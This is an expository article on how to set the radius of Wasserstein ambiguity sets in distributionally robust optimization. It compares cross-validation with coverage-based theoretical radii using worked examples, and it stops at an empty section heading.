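# Choosing the radius in distributionally robust optimization: cross-validation versus theoretical guarantees

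## Distributionally robust optimization and what its radius is for

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probabilities involved are themselves uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of candidate distributions for the random quantities, such as demand or returns, and chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over that set, called the ambiguity set. Herbert Scarf pioneered the approach in 1958 with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before seeing demand and knows only its mean and variance. Other early work also used moments to define the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set keeps implausible candidates that ample data could rule out. In the 2010s researchers turned to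 balls, which contain every distribution within some distance of the observed data.

Using a ball requires choosing its radius, ε (also written δ, ρ or r). Theorems provide radii with guarantees, but practitioners mostly ignore these and tune ε by cross-validation, which gives much smaller values. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the radius is meant to achieve, and it can serve more than one purpose.

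### Why the best decision on the data disappoints

Let x be the decision, ξ a random vector with m components, and h(x, ξ) the cost. The source distribution P generates the data, and the decision-maker would like to minimize the expected cost under P but sees only N independent draws ξ₁, …, ξ_N. The obvious substitute is to minimize the average cost on those draws:

$$\min_{x}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x,\xi_i).$$

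Operations researchers call this the sample average approximation (SAA), and in machine learning it goes by empirical risk minimization.

Suppose an investor must divide a sum between two funds and cares only about expected return. Over a short record, fund A happened to average 6% and fund B 4%, but their true expected returns are 4.5% and 5.5%. Using SAA, the investor would put everything into A and estimate a return of 6%, when the true expected return is 4.5%.

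The example is contrived, but the direction of the error is not. For any fixed decision the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the true expected cost. The minimum over decisions is not, because minimization favours decisions that the particular sample happened to flatter. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, set this out as a chain of inequalities. Write C(x) for the true expected cost of x, Ĉ(x) for its sample average, and x̂ for the SAA decision. Then

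$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat C(\hat x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\min_x \hat C(x)\big]\ \le\ \min_x \mathbb{E}\big[\hat C(x)\big]=\min_x C(x)\ \le\ C(\hat x).$$

On average, then, SAA's estimated cost is below the best achievable cost, while the actual cost of the decision it returns is at least as high as the best achievable cost. This gap appears even when the new data come from the same distribution as the sample.

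Kuhn and colleagues note that different fields call this effect the optimizer's curse, error maximization, optimization bias or overfitting. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) notes that the downward bias falls steadily as the sample size N grows, but its experiments show that the bias fades slowly and sometimes remains significant in large samples. Although the bias shrinks, the probability that SAA is too optimistic does not vanish as N grows, according to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023).

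### The worst case over a ball

DRO replaces the sample average with a worst case over distributions near the sample. The notion of "near" used most in what follows is the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. With P̂_N for the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each observation, the DRO problem is

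$$\hat J_N(\varepsilon)\;=\;\min_{x}\ \sup_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[h(x,\xi)\big].$$

At ε = 0 the ball contains only P̂_N, so the problem is SAA again. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that for many common cost functions the robust problem reduces to a finite convex program, often a linear one, which did much to make the approach practical. They also gave a reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure based on likelihood ratios. If the source distribution is continuous, a Wasserstein ball around P̂_N can contain it, but a Kullback–Leibler ball cannot, whatever its radius, because every distribution in that ball must put positive probability on each observed point.

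Solving the problem yields two things, a decision x̂_N and a number Ĵ_N. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the number a certificate, since its purpose is to serve as an upper bound on the true expected cost of the decision. Sometimes the bound fails, because the certificate depends on a random sample. The probability that it holds is its reliability:

$$\mathbb{P}^N\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_P[h(\hat x_N,\xi)]\le \hat J_N\,\big\}.$$

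A user who tolerates a failure probability β wants reliability of at least 1 − β.

In the two-fund example, measure the distance between two pairs of returns by adding the absolute differences, and let ε be in percentage points. In some distribution in the ball, A's average return is lower by the full ε, so a portfolio held entirely in A has a worst-case return of 6 − ε. An equal split has a worst-case return of 5 − ε/2, because lowering either fund's return by ε lowers the portfolio's return by only ε/2. The two worst-case returns are equal at ε = 2. Below that radius, DRO keeps everything in A and increasing ε only lowers the worst-case return, while above it DRO chooses the equal split. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove more generally that, without short-selling and under the usual norms, the robust portfolio converges to equal weights as the radius grows.

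### The radius as a regularization weight

The arithmetic of the funds is a special case of a useful formula. Take a cost that is convex in ξ and has bounded steepness, meaning that it never changes by more than κ per unit of distance moved by ξ (the Lipschitz constant), and suppose ξ can take any value in m-dimensional space. Then, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove,

$$\sup_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[h(x,\xi)\big]\;=\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x,\xi_i)\;+\;\varepsilon\,\kappa(x).$$

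The right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst case because the probability mass moves an average distance of at most ε, and each unit of distance adds at most κ to the cost. The bound is also tight if mass can move far enough. Moving a probability of ε/ρ a distance ρ in the direction in which the cost eventually grows fastest uses exactly the transport budget, and the gain approaches εκ as ρ increases. This argument requires ρ to grow without limit, so if the possible values of ξ are bounded, the formula is in general only an upper bound. For a cost made of finitely many affine pieces, κ is the size of the steepest gradient. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) extends the formula to balls centred on unevenly weighted data points, and *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh,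 2024) gives wider conditions under which the worst case and a regularized problem coincide.

The formula is the average loss plus a penalty with weight ε, a form familiar to statisticians. This correspondence also holds for some losses without bounded steepness if the distance is built from squared movements. For linear regression with squared error, Blanchet and colleagues recover the square-root LASSO, which minimizes the root mean squared residual plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. People have tuned such penalty weights on held-out data for decades, so it is unsurprising that they treat the DRO radius the same way.

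The formula also shows when the radius has no effect on the decision. In the newsvendor problem, the steepness of the cost in demand depends on the unit costs of overstocking and understocking but not on the order quantity, so the penalty is constant. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit the observation to Vishal Gupta, note that in such cases DRO and SAA have the same minimizers for every ε (again on unbounded support). A larger radius raises the certificate but does not change the order. Held-out cost is therefore the same for every candidate radius, and cross-validation cannot be used to select one.

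### Tuning the radius on held-out data

The simplest method is the holdout. The analyst sets aside part of the data for validation (a fifth in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's experiments), solves the DRO problem on the rest for each candidate radius, and keeps the radius whose decision has the lowest loss on the validation data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn then use the decision already computed for that radius, so the validation data are used only to choose the radius.

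Cross-validation in k folds uses the data more fully:

1. Fix a list of candidate radii, with zero among them so that SAA can win.
2. Split the N observations into k folds of equal size, often five.
3. Set one fold aside and solve the DRO problem on the other k − 1 folds, once for each candidate.
4. Score each resulting decision by its average cost on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat until every fold has served once for validation.
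6. Settle on one radius and solve the problem again with it on all N observations. This refit gives the decision and the certificate.

There are two ways to choose the radius by k-fold cross-validation. The usual one averages each candidate's validation loss over the k folds and picks the candidate with the lowest average. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead find the radius with the lowest validation loss in each fold and average those k radii.

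The fourth step matters most for what follows. Its score is the decision's average loss on more data from the source distribution, so it reflects neither the worst case nor the quality of the certificate.

Cross-validation measures even that imperfectly. Suppose fund A leads fund B in every set of training folds. SAA then chooses A each time, and its validation return over all the folds is again 6%, against 5% for the equal split. The usual version of cross-validation therefore picks a radius too small to change the decision, and the investor still earns 4.5%. Each decision is scored on a fold that was not used to make it, but all the folds come from the same record, in which fund A happened to do well. Blanchet and colleagues note, more formally, that holdout and leave-one-out validation do not guarantee consistent estimates in multivariate regression, and they are unsure whether a small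 number of folds, such as five, is always appropriate for the sample.

### Four aims for one radius

Much of the dispute over ε comes from comparing radii that people built for different purposes. It helps to keep four aims apart.

The most demanding statistical aim is coverage, which means that the ball contains the source distribution with probability at least 1 − β. Concentration inequalities, which bound how far P̂_N is likely to lie from P, give such a radius from N, m, β and an assumption about the tails. Coverage protects every decision and every cost function at once, so it requires a large radius. Blanchet and colleagues call this choice pessimistic because the criterion doesn't depend on the loss in the specific problem. For the two funds, the sample means are off by 1.5 points each, so the source distribution lies at least 3 points from the data and no smaller ball can contain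 it.

If the ball contains the source distribution P, the certificate is valid, because the worst-case cost over the ball cannot be lower than the cost under P. A certificate can also be valid when P is outside the ball. With ε = 1.5, P is well outside the ball, but the investor holds only A and the certified return is 4.5%, which is what A really earns. Guo also distinguishes covering the distribution from covering the cost in a specific task. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bootstrap to target valid certificates directly. They draw 50 resamples of size N with replacement, each of which misses roughly a third of the observations, and solve the problem on each resample for every candidate radius. They then take the smallest ε whose certificate exceeds the average cost on the missing observations in at least a share 1 − β of the resamples.

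Holdout and cross-validation pursue a different aim, which is low expected cost on fresh source data. For this aim, it doesn't matter if the certificate is wrong or the ball misses P, as long as the decision has low expected cost. In the example, any radius above 2 gives the equal split, which earns 5%, so increasing ε further gains nothing. However, the guarantees no longer hold when the radius is tuned for cost. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) states that high-probability coverage does not follow when the radius is selected heuristically.

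All three of these aims concern sampling error, the gap between P̂_N and P. The fourth concerns distribution shift, where the decision meets a target distribution P′ that differs from P. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, list overfitting and shift as separate sources of failure and present DRO as a remedy for both. One ball can indeed serve against both, but the radius each requires behaves quite differently. By the triangle inequality,

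$$W(\hat P_N,P')\ \ge\ W(P,P')-W(\hat P_N,P).$$

As data accumulate, the last term goes to zero, and so do the radii that theory prescribes for sampling error, but the distance from source to target does not change. Suppose that after the investment A's expected return drops to 1% while B's remains 5.5%. The equal split now has an expected return of 3.25%, and its certificate is valid only if ε is at least 3.5. A longer record of the old returns would not have revealed that number. A generous coverage radius might exceed it, but only by chance.

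| Aim | Smallest radius that meets it for the two funds | Method that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball contains the source distribution | at least 3 points | concentration bounds |
| Certificate valid for the chosen decision | 1.5 points | bootstrap calibration; any coverage radius, with slack |
| Lowest expected cost on fresh source data (of the decisions DRO selects) | just over 2 points | holdout, k-fold cross-validation |
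| Certificate still valid under the shifted target | 3.5 points for the shift described | information about the target |

The order of the radii in the middle column depends partly on the numbers in the example. A coverage radius is chosen for its guarantee and a cross-validated radius for low out-of-sample loss on data from the source, so a comparison on only one of these criteria cannot refute either choice. A fairer design measures the radii separately. In one experiment, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) records the radius chosen by five-fold cross-validation, the radius with the lowest test loss, and the smallest radius whose certificate holds in at least 95% of trials. Guo's experiments on newsvendor and portfolio problems show why this separation is needed, since calibrated ambiguity sets could improve reliability there without automatically giving smaller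 radii or better decisions.

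## Theorems on the radius that contains the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived the best-known coverage radius in a short argument from a theorem in probability. Guo presents this derivation as the classical construction. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (Qu, Jia and You, 2025) uses the same theorem to set a radius for problems in which the seller's price affects demand.

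### From a concentration bound to a radius

The theorem needs an assumption about the tails of the source distribution P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that for some exponent a > 1,

$$A=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp(\|\xi\|^a)\big]<\infty .$$

Any bounded ξ meets this condition. A normal distribution with unit variances meets it for every a between 1 and 2, but an exponential distribution does not, because exp(ξᵃ) grows faster than the density falls. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that heavy tails are a problem for SAA too, because the sample average of the cost may then fail to converge to its expectation, even for a fixed decision.

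Under this assumption, a result of Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, gives

$$\mathbb{P}^N\big\{W(P,\hat P_N)\ge\varepsilon\big\}\ \le\ \begin{cases}c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2N\varepsilon^{\max(m,2)}\big) & \text{if }\varepsilon\le 1,\\[2pt] c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2N\varepsilon^{a}\big) & \text{if }\varepsilon>1,\end{cases}$$

for every sample size N and every dimension m other than 2, where a similar bound holds with a logarithmic correction. The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on a, A and m, but not on N or ε. The left-hand side is essentially the probability that a ball of radius ε around the data misses the source distribution.

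To get a radius, set the right-hand side equal to the permitted failure probability β and solve for ε. In the first case, taking logarithms gives c₂Nε^max(m,2) = log(c₁/β), and therefore

$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}\qquad\text{if } N\ge \frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2}.$$

For smaller samples the second case applies, and the exponent is 1/a instead.

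The proof that the certificate is then valid takes two lines. By construction, the ball of radius ε_N(β) contains P with probability at least 1 − β. Whenever it does, P is one of the distributions competing for the worst case, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h(\hat x_N,\xi)]\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon_N(\beta)}\mathbb{E}_Q[h(\hat x_N,\xi)]\ =\ \hat J_N .$$

This argument is about P alone. If the decision-maker applies x̂_N under some other distribution, the inequality gives no assurance.

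Coverage also limits how much worse DRO's decision can be than x*, the best decision under P. If P is in the ball, then by the triangle inequality every other distribution in the ball is within 2ε of P. The worst-case cost of x* therefore exceeds its true cost by at most 2εκ(x*), where κ is again the steepness of the cost in ξ. DRO picks the decision with the lowest worst-case cost, so its certificate is no higher than the worst-case cost of x*. Since P is in the ball, the true cost of DRO's decision is no higher than the certificate, so it exceeds the true cost of x* by at most 2εκ(x*). Qu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their setting. The bound is informative only if the radius is small.

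For a fixed β, the radius shrinks to zero as N grows. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also let β decrease as N grows, and they prove that the certificate then converges to the lowest achievable expected cost, provided the cost is upper semicontinuous in ξ and grows at most linearly. They suggest, for example, β = exp(−√N). Since log(1/β) is then √N, the radius shrinks more slowly than for a fixed β, at the rate N^(−1/(2m)) for m above 2.

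### Why a Kullback–Leibler ball cannot do the same

The proof above would work equally well with any other measure of distance, as long as some ball around the empirical distribution could contain the source. The Kullback–Leibler divergence fails at this step when ξ is continuous. With distinct observations, the divergence between P̂_N and a candidate Q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_N\,\|\,Q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{1/N}{Q(\{\xi_i\})},$$

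which is infinite for a continuous P, since P gives every observed point zero probability.

Reversing the two arguments does not help, because KL(Q‖P̂_N) is infinite whenever Q places any probability outside the N observed points, and a continuous P places all of its probability there. With either order, a ball of any finite radius contains P with probability zero, however large N is. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) accordingly describes the Kullback–Leibler ball as limited to discrete distributions.

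The Wasserstein distance avoids the difficulty because a mass of 1/N at one point is close to the same mass spread over a small neighbourhood, even though no likelihood ratio exists between the two. Kullback–Leibler balls can still be useful for continuous data, since a certificate can be valid even if the ball does not contain the true distribution, but justifying them requires a different argument.

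### The curse of dimensionality

The coverage radius falls as N^(−1/max(m,2)), where N is the sample size and m is the dimension. In one dimension the rate is N^(−1/2), so halving the radius takes four times as much data. In ten dimensions the rate is N^(−1/10), and halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. In twenty dimensions the factor is over a million. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives a general rule of this kind, with a factor that grows exponentially in the dimension.

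The exponent comes from the way Fournier and Guillin compare the two distributions at every scale at once. Suppose ξ lies in a cube with sides of length 1. Cut it into 2ᵐ cubes with sides half as long, cut each of those in the same way, and continue. After ℓ rounds there are 2^(mℓ) cubes with sides of length 2^(−ℓ). The share of the sample in each cube differs from the cube's true probability because of sampling error, and these errors add up to roughly √(2^(mℓ)/N) or less. Correcting them means moving that amount of mass over a distance of order 2^(−ℓ). Up to constants, then, level ℓ contributes at most

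$$2^{-\ell}\cdot\min\Big\{1,\ \sqrt{2^{m\ell}/N}\Big\}$$

to the Wasserstein distance. If m = 1, the contributions shrink as the cubes get smaller, and the total is of order N^(−1/2). If m is above 2, they grow until there are about as many cubes as observations. The sides at that level have length N^(−1/m), and this sets the size of the total. If m = 2, every level up to that point contributes about equally, which explains the logarithm.

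Fournier and Guillin use the uniform distribution on a cube to show that this rate cannot be improved in general. If the cube is divided into about N equal cells, then with a probability that does not vanish as N grows, half of the cells contain no observation. A fixed share of the probability in each empty cell has to travel a distance of order N^(−1/m) to reach an observation. Some distributions have much faster rates. If ξ takes only two values, the distance falls as N^(−1/2) whatever the dimension. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, also mentions work that replaces m with the "true" dimension of the distribution when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The curse of dimensionality therefore applies to data that spread out in all m directions.

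Accepting a higher failure probability β does not shrink the radius much either, because the radius depends on β through log(c₁/β) raised to the power 1/m. If c₁ were 1 and m were 10, raising β a hundredfold from 0.05% to 5% would reduce the radius by only about 9%.

Several later works treat this slow rate as the main defect of the coverage radius. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) states that the radius shrinks too slowly even for problems in moderate dimensions. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) makes the same criticism, then adds structural assumptions to recover a faster rate. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, observe that in high dimension the radius barely changes as the sample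 size grows. Their theorem, like others of its kind, reaches the rate N^(−1/2) by proving the certificate valid without first proving coverage.

Fournier bounds the average distance between P and P̂_N with explicit constants, whereas a coverage radius must exceed the distance in nearly all samples. For a distribution on a ten-dimensional Euclidean ball of diameter 1, his bound is 5.73·N^(−1/10). At N = 100 this equals 3.6, but two distributions on that ball can be at most 1 apart. The bound drops below 1 only after about 38 million observations.

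If the radius is larger than the diameter of the support, the ambiguity set contains every distribution on the support, including the one that puts all its probability on the outcome with the greatest loss. DRO then minimizes the maximum loss, and the data have no influence on the decision. Le and Malick show that the radius can be too large even when it is smaller than the diameter. For each loss function under consideration, they take the average distance from a draw of P to the nearest point at which the loss is greatest, and they define the critical radius as the smallest of these averages. Once the radius exceeds this value by a small margin, then with high probability at least one loss function has a worst-case expected loss equal to its maximum, which makes its certificate valid but vacuous.

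### Three reasons for a smaller radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend ε_N(β) for practical use, because it leads to over-conservative decisions. They give three reasons, the first of which is that the constants c₁ and c₂ are loose. One can compute them from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but the resulting ball misses P with a probability far below the β that the user was willing to accept.

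In later work, Fournier derived constants by repeating the known proofs with more careful arithmetic, and compared them with a lower bound that holds in large samples. For the Euclidean norm in eight or more dimensions, his constants are at worst about 15 times too large, and he hopes that even this is pessimistic. Perfect constants would therefore be a great improvement, but they would not change the rate. For a uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional ball of diameter 1, Fournier's lower bound is about 0.48·N^(−1/10), and by that formula an average distance of 0.1 still requires nearly six million observations.

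Their second reason is that the certificate can remain an upper bound when P is outside the ball, as it did for the two funds at ε = 1.5. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the smallest radius that keeps certificates valid often shrinks much faster than the coverage radius.

The third reason is that the formula for ε_N(β) does not depend on the training data. Two samples of the same size get the same radius, even if one is tightly clustered and the other widely scattered. A radius that can vary with the data uses the information in the sample more efficiently.

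For these reasons, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider it prudent to calibrate the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation. Another practical obstacle, not on their list, is that the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on A, an expectation under the unknown distribution P. A user therefore has to assume a limit on how heavy the tails are before computing anything. The formula of Qu and colleagues has a similar gap, since it contains two constants whose values they don't give. A theorem of this type shows that a suitable radius exists and how it scales with N, but doesn't give its numerical value.

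### A worked example in ten dimensions

The following example is original to this text. It uses a well-behaved source distribution and a simple cost, so that each radius can be calculated and compared. Let ξ be normal in m = 10 dimensions, with independent components of variance 1 and a mean vector μ of length 1. The cost is

$$h(x,\xi)=-x\cdot\xi+\tfrac12|x|^2 .$$

The vector x can represent a set of positions that earn x·ξ and incur a charge that rises with their size. The decision-maker does not know μ but has N = 100 observations with sample mean ξ̄, and measures distance with the Euclidean norm.

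The true expected cost of a decision is −x·μ + ½|x|², which equals ½|x − μ|² − ½. The best decision is x = μ, with an expected cost of −0.5. The SAA decision is x = ξ̄. Its true expected cost averages −0.45 over random samples, because the average of |ξ̄ − μ|² is m/N = 0.1. Its in-sample cost, −½|ξ̄|², averages −0.55.

For DRO, the cost is linear in ξ with steepness |x|, so the regularization formula gives a worst-case cost of

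$$-x\cdot\bar\xi+\varepsilon|x|+\tfrac12|x|^2 .$$

For any length t of x, the best direction is that of ξ̄. It remains to minimize −t|ξ̄| + εt + ½t² over t ≥ 0. The solution is t = |ξ̄| − ε, or zero if ε exceeds |ξ̄|. The DRO solution is therefore the sample mean shortened by ε, with certificate −½(|ξ̄| − ε)², as long as ε is below |ξ̄|.

Consider first the radius with the lowest expected cost. Let u be the vector of length 1 in the direction of ξ̄, so that the robust decision is ξ̄ − εu. Its mean squared distance from μ is

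$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar\xi-\varepsilon u-\mu|^2=\frac{m}{N}-2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\cdot(\bar\xi-\mu)\big]+\varepsilon^2 .$$

Stein's identity, a consequence of integration by parts for normal variables, replaces the expectation in the middle with 1/N times the expected divergence of u. In m dimensions that divergence is (m − 1)/|ξ̄|. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u\cdot(\bar\xi-\mu)\big]=\frac{m-1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{|\bar\xi|}\right]\approx 0.09\times 0.97\approx 0.087 .$$

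The mean squared distance is lowest when ε equals this number, so the best radius for expected cost is about 0.09. The calculation ignores samples in which |ξ̄| is below ε, which have negligible probability at so small a radius. The average expected cost at this radius is −0.454, slightly better than the −0.450 for SAA.

A valid certificate requires more. The certificate is valid when the true expected cost of the decision, −t(u·μ) + ½t², is no greater than −½t². Substituting t = |ξ̄| − ε and simplifying turns this into

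$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ u\cdot(\bar\xi-\mu).$$

The right-hand side is the random quantity whose mean was used in the previous calculation. In this problem, the radius with the lowest expected cost therefore equals the average radius needed for the certificate to be valid, and at that radius the certificate fails in about half of all samples. To first order, the quantity has a standard deviation of about 0.096. If it is treated as normal, the certificate is valid with 95% probability at a radius of 0.087 + 1.645 × 0.096, or about 0.25.

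Coverage requires a far larger ball. To turn P into P̂_N, all the probability must end up on the 100 observed points. Each bit of it travels at least as far as the nearest of them, so W(P, P̂_N) is at least the average distance from a fresh draw of ξ to the nearest observation. (Fournier uses the same idea for his lower bound and credits it to Pagès.) The density of ξ is nowhere higher than (2π)⁻⁵, and a ten-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π⁵r¹⁰/120. The probability that a fresh draw lands within r of a particular observation is therefore at most the product of these, r¹⁰/3840. For 100 observations it is at most

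$$\frac{100\,r^{10}}{3840}=\frac{r^{10}}{38.4},$$

which reaches 1 at r = 38.4^(1/10) ≈ 1.44. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds r, so

$$W(P,\hat P_N)\ \ge\ \int_0^{1.44}\Big(1-\frac{r^{10}}{38.4}\Big)\,dr\ =\ \frac{10}{11}\times 1.44\ \approx\ 1.31 .$$

This holds for every sample, so no ball with a radius below about 1.31 can contain the source distribution. The real distance is larger, because the calculation treats the density as if it were at its peak everywhere. At a radius of 1.31, DRO chooses x = 0 unless |ξ̄| is above 1.31. The length of ξ̄ averages 1.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it exceeds 1.31 in roughly 0.3% of samples. In the rest, the decision-maker takes no position and gives up all of the available gain.

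| Radius | Significance | Average expected cost of the decision | Average certificate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAA | −0.450 | −0.550 | about 18% |
| 0.09 | lowest expected cost | −0.454 | −0.460 | about half |
| 0.25 | certificate valid with 95% probability | −0.440 | −0.320 | about 95% |
| 1.31 | lower limit for any coverage radius | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use in their consistency proof, explains the size of the gap. It states that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages of any function whose steepness is at most 1. One such function is the distance from ξ to the nearest observation, which is zero on all the data and averages at least 1.31 on fresh draws. A ball that contains P therefore needs a radius of at least 1.31.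 But the costs of the decisions in the example are all linear in ξ, unlike this function, and their sampling error per unit of steepness is never more than |ξ̄ − μ|, which is below 0.43 in 95% of samples. In those samples, a radius of 0.43 is enough to bound the true cost of every decision x simultaneously, even though the ball does not contain P.

The example also helps to rank the three reasons for distrusting ε_N(β). Neither sharper constants nor a radius that adapts to the data could bring a coverage radius below 1.31, because that limit applies to every sample and does not depend on the constants in a concentration bound. Only the second reason, that a certificate can be valid without coverage, accounts for the drop from 1.31 to 0.25. The practical advice also combines two targets. In this problem, the target radius is near 0.25 for a bootstrap calibrated for valid certificates and near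 0.09 for cross-validation, and the larger radius gives a slightly higher expected cost than SAA.

More data would narrow the gap very slowly. The lower limit on the coverage radius is (10/11)·(3840/N)^(1/10), so reducing it from 1.31 to 0.65 takes 102,400 observations. Reducing it to 0.25, the radius that already gives valid certificates with 100 observations, takes more than 1.5 billion.

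## Theorems that justify much smaller radii

In the ten-dimensional example, a ball needs a radius of at least 1.31 to contain the source distribution, but a radius of 0.25 gives a valid certificate in 95% of samples. Several later theorems justify smaller radii by guaranteeing something weaker than coverage, and most of these radii shrink at about N^(−1/2) in any fixed dimension. All of these theorems assume that future outcomes come from the same distribution as the data.

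### Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference

Let x* be the decision with the lowest expected cost under the source distribution P. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) requires the ball to contain some distribution under which x* is optimal, but that distribution need not be P.

If the cost is convex in x and x is unconstrained, then x is optimal under a distribution Q exactly when the expected gradient of the cost is zero. This leads to the profile function,

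$$R_N(x)=\inf\big\{W(Q,\hat P_N):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_x h(x,\xi)]=0\big\},$$

which is the distance from the data to the nearest distribution that makes x optimal. A ball of radius ε contains such a distribution if and only if R_N(x) ≤ ε. The right radius is therefore the 1 − β quantile of R_N(x*). Since x* is optimal under P itself, R_N(x*) is at most W(P, P̂_N), so this radius is never larger than the smallest coverage radius.

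This radius is usually far smaller than the one needed for coverage. Coverage requires matching P in every region of an m-dimensional space, while the requirement here is a finite set of equations, one for each component of x. By the central limit theorem, the average gradient at x* on the data differs from zero by an amount of order N^(−1/2), and moving every observation by a distance of that order is enough to make it zero.

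Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derive the limiting distribution of the profile function. With Euclidean distance, and with W measuring the root mean squared movement, it has a simple form:

$$N\,R_N(x^*)^2\ \Rightarrow\ H^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_P[DD^\top]\big)^{-1}H .$$

Here H is a normal vector with the same covariance as the gradient at x*, and D is the matrix of derivatives of that gradient with respect to ξ.

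In the ten-dimensional example, the gradient is x − ξ and x* is the mean μ, so the condition requires Q to have mean μ. The smallest change that achieves this is to shift every observation by μ − ξ̄, so the profile function at x* is |ξ̄ − μ|. Its 95% quantile is 0.43 for N = 100, a third of the lower limit for coverage. In the previous section, the same number was the ε needed to bound the true cost of every decision at once, so in this problem the profile radius also gives valid certificates.

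That is a feature of linear costs, and the general theorem is weaker. For linear and logistic regression, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy prove that the certificate lies within a constant times N^(−1/2) of the lowest achievable expected cost, with a limiting probability of at least 1 − 2β. They also prove that DRO's decision satisfies R_N(x) ≤ ε, so it belongs to the confidence region they construct for x*. Neither result establishes that the certificate bounds the true expected cost of DRO's own decision. Both are asymptotic, with the dimension fixed as N grows.

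### The radius for the square-root LASSO

The square-root LASSO illustrates how to compute a radius from the theory. Suppose a response Y equals b*·X plus an error e, which is independent of the m predictors X and has mean zero and variance σ². If the ball allows the predictors to move but not the responses, and each movement is measured by its largest component, then robust least squares over the ball is exactly the square-root LASSO with penalty weight ε.

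The true coefficients b* are optimal when the errors are uncorrelated with the predictors, that is, when E[eX] = 0. In a finite sample, the average of eX is not zero but roughly σZ/√N, where Z is normal with covariance E[XXᵀ]. The profile function measures how far the predictors must move to remove this accidental correlation. Its exact limit depends on b*, so Blanchet, Kang and Murthy bound it by a quantity that does not. For normal errors this gives the following procedure:

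1. Estimate E[XXᵀ] by its sample average.
2. Simulate many draws of Z with that covariance and record the largest absolute component of each.
3. Take the 1 − β quantile of those maxima.
4. Multiply it by √(π/(π − 2)), which is about 1.66, and divide by √N.

The error variance does not appear because noisier errors increase both the accidental correlation and the effect of moving a predictor by a given distance, and these two increases cancel.

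For predictors in standard units, a union bound replaces the simulated quantile with Φ⁻¹(1 − β/(2m)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and m is the number of predictors. With 300 predictors, 350 observations and β = 5%, the radius is 0.33. Doubling the number of predictors raises it by less than 5%, because the formula grows as √(log m). The radius of 0.33 uses the square root of π/(π − 2), as the underlying bound implies. The published formula uses π/(π − 2) itself, about 2.75, which is safe but would raise the radius to 0.55.

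Even the smaller factor can be too large. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy also derive the exact limit for a Euclidean version of the penalty. Compared with this limit, the bound on the squared radius is too large by a factor of 2.75·(1 + |b*|²/σ²) if the predictors are uncorrelated with unit variance. When the predictors explain three quarters of the variance of the response, that factor is 11, so the radius is 3.3 times as large as necessary.

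One can remove the slack by estimating b* and simulating from the exact limit. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen give a general recipe for this, in which the analyst solves the SAA problem, substitutes its solution for x* in the limiting distribution, simulates that distribution, and takes the quantile. The procedure solves the DRO problem only once, whereas cross-validation solves it for every candidate radius on every fold.

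For logistic regression, the distance is not squared and the procedure is even simpler. The radius is 1/√N times the 1 − β quantile of the norm of a normal vector with covariance E[XXᵀ].

### Finite-sample bounds with a remainder

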